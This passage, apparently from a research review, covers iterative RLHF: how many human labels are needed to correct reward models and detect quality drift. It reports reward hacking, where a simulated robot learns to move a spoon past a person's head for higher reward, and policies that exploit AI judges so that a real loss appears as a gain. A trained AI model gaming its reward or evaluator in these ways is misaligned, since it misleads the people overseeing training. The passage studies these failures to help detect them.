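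Asghari and colleagues chose pairs by how uncertain their outcome was, which avoids comparing two answers that the reward model already ranks confidently. But both answers still come from the current policy, so a good answer that the policy no longer produces won't appear in any comparison.

### Errors that survive new labels

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early study of simulated robots and Atari games, concluded that people should give feedback throughout training and not only at the start. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) later found that the reward model may still be wrong about the goal even with this continued feedback.

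They first trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of simulated robots' movements. The labels came from each task's true reward function, so they contained no human error. The reward models ranked new pairs well, but robots trained on their scores mostly failed:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs (%) | Success with the learned reward (%) | Success with the true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
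| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10 | 83 |
| Feeding a person | 97.6 | 60 | 99 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1 | 97 |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving further in that direction instead of being close to the mouth. Training then led the robot to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, which scored higher than feeding the person.

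In a preliminary experiment by Tien and colleagues, a robot's true reward and success rate stayed poor through 50 rounds of new labels, although a few labels on the new behaviour ought to correct such a mistake. In each round, they recorded ten movements by the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original recordings, and updated the reward model and the policy. Even with their smallest set of 40 original recordings, this would produce 445 new comparisons a round. The reward model's test error was very low despite the robot's poor performance.

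In every round of the experiment, both the reward model and the policy continued from their previous versions. Wolf and colleagues found that continuing with an overoptimised policy prevents recovery, so restarting might have produced a better result. The experiment also involved small networks and robot movements, so it is weak evidence about how often language models would fail in the same way.

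Some of the errors probably came from limits on what the reward model could learn, which more labels of the same kind wouldn't fix. In the scratching task, neither a larger dataset nor a larger reward model was enough. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly recorded whether the robot had completed a scratch. The reward model's inputs already included the positions and forces needed to infer this, but the model had relied on simpler patterns.

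Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining the reward model can even reinforce the errors a policy exploits. In their small-scale simulations, this was especially likely when the reward model was too limited to represent the true reward. The labels came from the true reward, so labelling mistakes were not the cause.

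They trace the problem to a policy that treats the reward model as fixed, although its own answers will become the next training data. A policy that took this into account would expect people to mark down an overrated answer, and the reward model to lower its scores as a result. If the reward model learns by minimising squared error, this policy would maximise

r − a × (r − U)

where r is an answer's current score, U is its true reward, and a measures how much correcting that score would affect the scores of the policy's answers overall. In the earlier three-answer example, the bad answer C has a score of 1.5 and a true reward of −2, while the good answer A correctly scores 1. If a is 0.5, C's value falls to −0.25 and A's stays at 1. Any value of a above one-seventh is enough to put A ahead.

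Gauthier and colleagues use an approximation of this correction as a penalty during policy training. In their tests with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, training with the penalty produced better-aligned answers than standard repeated training. The penalty doesn't change the labelling process, so a developer who already collects new labels each round could add it without collecting more.

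## How many human labels are enough to guide training and to detect drift?

Developers can add human labels to the reward model's training data to correct its mistakes, or keep them out of training and use them to check whether people still prefer the policy's answers. The check requires labels that have never been used in training, because a reward model fits the labels it trains on, and its agreement with them is weak evidence of how accurate it is elsewhere. Once a check is over, developers can move its labels into the training data, since checking the next version of the policy will require new labels anyway.

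### Finding the labels worth correcting

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested how far a few human corrections can go when a language model does most of the labelling. Their method repeats a cycle on a fixed set of answer pairs:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a description of the task, the user's principles for judging and a few examples.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. The researchers subtract the score of the answer labelled worse from the score of the answer labelled better.
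3. They sort the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern the reward model learned from the rest of the data. A gap near or below zero means that it doesn't fit, and many of these labels are wrong.
4. They reverse the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone, and people label the pairs that come next.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, which appear several times each to give them more weight, and on the machine-labelled pairs with large gaps. The cycle then restarts from the scoring step.

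The best results came from running the cycle on a random quarter of each dataset. On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations from Anthropic, agreement with human preferences on separate test pairs rose to 89.6%, from 74.7% for GPT-4o. People labeled 6% of the full dataset, or about 24% of the quarter. On summaries of Reddit posts, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7% of the data.

The corrections in these tests came from human labels already in the datasets, so the experiment measures how well the method chooses pairs, not how well hired raters would label them. The 89.6% is also surprisingly high. Anthropic's reward model agreed with people on 67% to 74% of comparisons, which suggests that the labels in this test were easier to predict than usual.

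How the human labels enter training matters as much as their number. The next table shows agreement after five cycles in a separate experiment. The first reward model's agreement was about 75% on both datasets.

| Version | Conversations (%) | Summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| Human labels, without extra weight or filtering | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Full method | 87.7 | 83.7 |

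The versions in the last two rows used the same number of human labels. In the middle row, these labels had almost no effect because uncorrected machine labels far outnumbered them.

Xu and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on the relabelled data. On conversations, the policy beat the starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a policy trained on human labels alone and 49.2% for one trained on GPT-4o's labels. They think their filtering removed noisy human labels. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the policies' answers, and a language model may favour policies trained partly on another language model's preferences.

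### Why 6% of a dataset doesn't mean 6% of a loop

The useful number of human labels depends on how many distinct mistakes the reward model makes, and the size of the dataset is a poor guide to that. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 6% is 6,000 labels. Dong and colleagues' three rounds produced at most 60,000 pairs, so 6% would be at most 3,600. Using twice as many prompts would have doubled both the pairs and the 6% label count without making people's preferences any harder to learn.

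In a fixed dataset, each human correction also helps the reward model label similar pairs. But if the policy writes new responses each round, corrections from round 1 may not cover the responses in round 4.

The method for finding mistakes would also need to change. Xu and colleagues look for pairs where GPT-4o's label disagrees with the reward model's scores. In a closed loop, the reward model supplies the labels, so the answer labelled better always has the higher score and no pairs disagree. A second labeller would restore some disagreement, but only where the two make different mistakes.

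The method could still miss the most damaging mistakes. An answer that exploits the reward model gets a very high score, so the method treats its pair as one of the most reliable. Xu and colleagues do have people check a sample of the pairs rated reliable, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. That is enough to notice that GPT-4o has badly misunderstood the task, but probably not to notice one exploit. In a loop, people should label some of the highest-scoring answers as well as the doubtful ones.

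No experiment has shown how many corrections per round would keep a reward model accurate for a real policy and real raters. The 20,000 labels that were enough in Asghari and colleagues' online experiment came from a simulator.

### How many comparisons a check needs

The number needed for a check is easier to calculate. Suppose raters see the current policy's answer and an earlier policy's answer to the same prompt, in random order, and pick the better one. If quality hasn't changed, the current policy should win 50% of the time. The number of comparisons needed to detect a fall is roughly

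n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (size of the fall)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, which checks for changes in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of the stated size. The 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when the two policies are evenly matched. For a fall from 50% to 45%, the result is about 780.

| Win rate falls from 50% to | Comparisons needed |
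|---|---|
| 49% | 19,600 |
| 48% | 4,900 |
| 45% | 780 |
| 40% | 190 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many comparisons. The workers in Ye and colleagues' study spent 30 seconds to a minute on each pair, so 780 comparisons would take one person between 6.5 and 13 hours. Detecting a moderate decline therefore takes little work by the standards of model training, though careful judgements of long answers would take longer.

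The figure applies when raters compare the two policies directly. If they instead compare each policy with a third model, both win rates are uncertain, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 1,560 comparisons for each policy.

### Letting the reward model do part of the checking

Reward-model scores can reduce this number without replacing people. The developer scores a large set of answer pairs with the reward model and asks people to label a random subset. The developer then measures the average difference between the reward model's verdicts and people's on that subset, and uses it to correct the estimate from the large set. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

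If the correlation between the scores and the human labels is ρ, the scores explain a share ρ² of the variation in those labels. With unlimited scored pairs and the best weighting, the number of human labels falls to

n × (1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.6 between the reward model's verdicts and people's reduces the number of human comparisons needed from 780 to about 500. When each policy wins about half the time and the reward model errs equally in both directions, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so 0.6 corresponds to 80% agreement.

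| Agreement with people | Correlation | Human comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | – | 780 |
| 67% | 0.34 | 690 |
| 74% | 0.48 | 600 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 500 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 280 |

If agreement fell from 74% to 67% as the policy improved, which happened with Anthropic's reward model, the number of labels saved would drop from 180 to 90.

The reward model doesn't have to score an enormous number of pairs. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for when the number of scored pairs is finite. At a correlation of 0.6, it requires about 610 human labels if the reward model scores 1,560 pairs, and about 520 if it scores 7,800. Scoring more pairs hardly helps, since the number of human labels required can't fall below 500.

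Kim also shows how to divide human labels between easy and hard material. In one example, AI ratings explain 80% of the variation in human ratings on 500 items and 30% on another 500. The design that needs the fewest human ratings has people rate 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second. In the cases Kim calculated, dividing labels this way reduced the number of human ratings needed by at most 12.9% compared with sampling everything at the same rate.

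### Why the correlation has to be measured again

A correlation measured in one round may be wrong in the next because training changes the answers. In the three-answer example, a frozen reward model ranked 95% of the policy's pairs correctly at the start, 72% after two rounds and 41% after three, which correspond to correlations of about 0.9, 0.4 and −0.2. A developer who used the starting correlation to plan the check after the third round would collect only about 150 human labels, but the check would need more than 700 because the scores would be almost useless by then.

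Even a small sample keeps the estimate unbiased if its labels are new. Reusing the old correction is worse because it can bias the estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the true win rate differs between the labelled sample and the answers under test. This happens when a policy has drifted since people labelled the sample.

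They recommend another correction, which uses the judge's error rates. Let q₁ be the share of real wins that the judge recognises and q₀ the share of real losses. If the judge reports a win rate of p, the corrected rate is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. A policy that really wins 45% of the time has a reported win rate of 57%, and the formula corrects this to 45%. The correction still works if the true win rate changes, as long as q₁ and q₀ stay the same.

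But a policy that learns to exploit the judge changes the judge's error rates. If the judge now recognises only 60% of losses, it reports a win rate of 62.5%, which the developer would correct to 54% using the old error rates. That looks like a four-point gain, although human labels would show a five-point loss.

This correction can also require more human labels than using no judge. With a true win rate of 50% and equal error rates, it saves labels only if the judge agrees with people more than about 85% of the time. At 80% agreement, it requires 1.8 times as many human labels as using no judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human votes alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

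### When a judge can at most halve the work

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that combining a judge's yes-or-no verdicts with a random sample of human labels can reduce the number of human labels needed for an unbiased estimate by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. If ρ is 0.6, 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate at most as precise as about 156 human labels would give alone.

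Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers succeed. The judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it provides.

For example, suppose that people find 95% of a policy's answers acceptable and that a judge agrees with them on 93% of answers. The theorem applies, so a check that takes 1,000 human labels without the judge will still take at least 500 with it. Agreement this high is easy to achieve when failures are rare. A judge that approved every answer would agree with people 95% of the time but provide no information about which answers are bad.

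The theorem doesn't apply to the earlier calculation with a 50% win rate, because a judge with 80% agreement is well above 50%. Only the limit based on ρ matters there, and the judge's agreement would have to exceed about 85% to save more than half of the labels.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, yes-or-no verdicts from a judge model cut the number of human labels needed by more than half only when strong models judged a much weaker one. When GPT-4 judged chat answers on MT-Bench, the best possible reduction sometimes came close to half but never reached it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped slightly.

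Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than answering. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, the limit on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. There is evidence that reward models can be easier to learn than policies, which gives some reason to expect larger savings on certain tasks. But exploitation makes judging harder, because training selects answers that the judge scores too highly.

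### What a panel of AI judges is worth

A developer might try to avoid human labels by asking several AI judges and trusting the majority. Shared errors limit such a panel just as they limit an ensemble of reward models. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of c, a panel of n judges has the statistical weight of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent judges. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/c and never exceeds it.

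*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not have raised this above about 2.6.

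The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. On pairs of answers from RewardBench, which are closer to the comparisons used in preference training, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

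More accurate judges may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of a set of preference pairs. Although the three came from different companies, their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten weaker judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, was worth 3.5.

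The weaker panel was still less accurate. On the pairs that both panels judged, its majority was right 60% of the time, compared with 93% for the three stronger models. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number, which measures how much independent information a panel holds, doesn't predict accuracy or give the number of judges that could replace the panel.

Changing the prompt adds less variety among judges than changing the model. *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers labelling product data for online shops, reports that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth 2.6 independent votes. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

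Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, estimated how many people a panel of AI judges could replace, which none of these figures shows. Because people often disagree, the researchers measured how well a panel reproduced the spread of human answers to each question, such as a split of 60%, 30% and 10%. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would estimate that spread equally well.

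On three sets of language questions, the combined answers of 32 AI judges were as accurate as those of 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. On comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 did as well as 1.5 people. An unlimited number of similar judges would raise the first three figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. The number of people a panel can match depends on its task. When Li and colleagues measured the variety of the judges' errors instead of accuracy, the first three panels matched between 4.2 and 6.5 people.

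A developer can't subtract these numbers from the 780 comparisons in a drift check, because these numbers describe votes on a single question. A drift check needs votes on many different prompts, and a bias that all the judges share could affect every vote.

Human labels can make a panel of reward models more useful by revealing the models' biases. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combined 174 reward models on 1,865 labelled pairs, using half of the pairs to learn how far to trust each model. After this calibration, keeping all 174 gave better probability estimates than keeping only the five most accurate. A model that is wrong in a predictable way still provides information. But calibration took more than 900 labelled pairs, and it could become out of date as the policy changes.

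### What developers disclose about human data

Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) is the best-known disclosure of a small share of human-annotated data. The whole alignment process used about 20,000 human-annotated examples. Half went into supervised fine-tuning, and the other half, a dataset called HelpSteer2, went into reward model training and preference training. Nvidia's pipeline generated more than 98% of the fine-tuning and preference data.

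That percentage understates the influence of the human labels, because a label used to train a reward model can affect every score the model later gives, while a synthetic example affects training once. The figure also describes one model family in 2024, so it isn't a guide to what leading developers do now.

*ALMA* (2024) reports 11 rounds of training with less than 1% of the usual amount of human annotation, and a final model that scored close to Meta's Llama 3 Instruct on chat benchmarks. Another reward model measured the progress from round to round, so the steady rise in scores is weak evidence that people would have preferred each new version.

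More recent disclosures show that human labels have become hard to count. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a new reward model trained on pairs from four public preference datasets. Qwen3.5-397B, a large language model, wrote a structured evaluation of each pair, and the researchers discarded pairs where its verdict contradicted the dataset's label, leaving about 109,000. One dataset had combined automatic filtering with human verification, and another had made its pairs by putting bugs into working programs. Human judgement affects some of these labels directly, some indirectly and some not at all, so no single percentage can describe the human contribution.

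Filtering by agreement removes wrong labels, but it also removes pairs that people labeled correctly and the language model labeled incorrectly. Those are the pairs from which a reward model could learn something it couldn't learn from the language model's labels.

Meta's continued use of new human rankings in *CharacterFlywheel* is at the other extreme. These approaches differ partly in price. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost instead of equal size. Synthetic data achieved high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. Human data caught up on helpfulness only at budgets about 100 times as large, and didn't catch up on summarisation at any budget tested.

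These results support using synthetic labels for most of a training set. They don't apply to testing a reward model, where a synthetic label is useful only if its errors differ from that model's.

### What changes the number

How often to check depends on how fast the policy changes. Suppose quality falls slowly, with each version losing to the one before it by one point. Detecting that drop in a single round takes 19,600 comparisons. After five rounds the total drop is about five points, and 780 comparisons between the latest policy and the original are enough to detect it. Checking against a fixed earlier policy therefore takes far fewer comparisons than checking consecutive versions against each other.

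The check should compare the current policy with the best earlier version as well as the original. In the three-answer example, the true reward peaks in round 2, but the round 4 policy is still better than the original. A developer who compared it only with the original would see an improvement and keep training.

Frequent checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten independent checks have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Lowering the rate to 0.5% per check keeps the total chance below 5%, but each check then needs about 1,330 comparisons instead of 780. Measuring the KL divergence requires no labels, so a developer can use it to run human checks only when the policy has moved substantially.

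A decline on new types of prompt can be hidden in the average win rate. Suppose the win rate on medical questions, which make up a tenth of all prompts, drops from 50% to 30%. The overall win rate falls by only two percentage points, which takes 4,900 comparisons to detect. If the developer tests medical questions separately, about 47 comparisons are enough. Detecting a drop of that size in any one of ten prompt types would take about 470 comparisons in total, before allowing for the extra false alarms from running ten tests. But this works only for types the developer has thought to separate.

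Rare failures are harder still to see in a win rate. If 1% of answers become so bad that they always lose, the win rate falls by half a point, and detecting that takes about 78,000 comparisons. Reading answers and looking for the failure directly is far more efficient. The number of random answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example is about 3 divided by the failure's frequency:

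| Frequency of the failure | Answers to read |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Automatic screening can reduce these numbers. If a filter makes a failure ten times as common among the answers that people read, they need to read only a tenth as many. But the filter has to detect the failure, and raters have to know what they are looking for, because they can't measure a failure from a vague sense that something is off, like the one GPT-4o's testers had.

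Rater errors increase the number of comparisons needed for every check based on win rates. If a rater picks the wrong answer at random 10% of the time, a true five-point fall appears as a four-point fall in the votes, and the number of comparisons needed to detect it rises from 780 to about 1,230. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all their disagreement came from independent mistakes, each would be wrong about 16% of the time, and the check would need about 1,730 comparisons.

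More labels can't correct a bias that raters share. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used source of human preferences produced much worse models than another, and that removing duplicates and restricting the topics didn't close the gap. If raters enjoy flattery, a larger sample only measures that preference more precisely. A developer should therefore test raters on pairs with known flaws before paying for thousands of labels.
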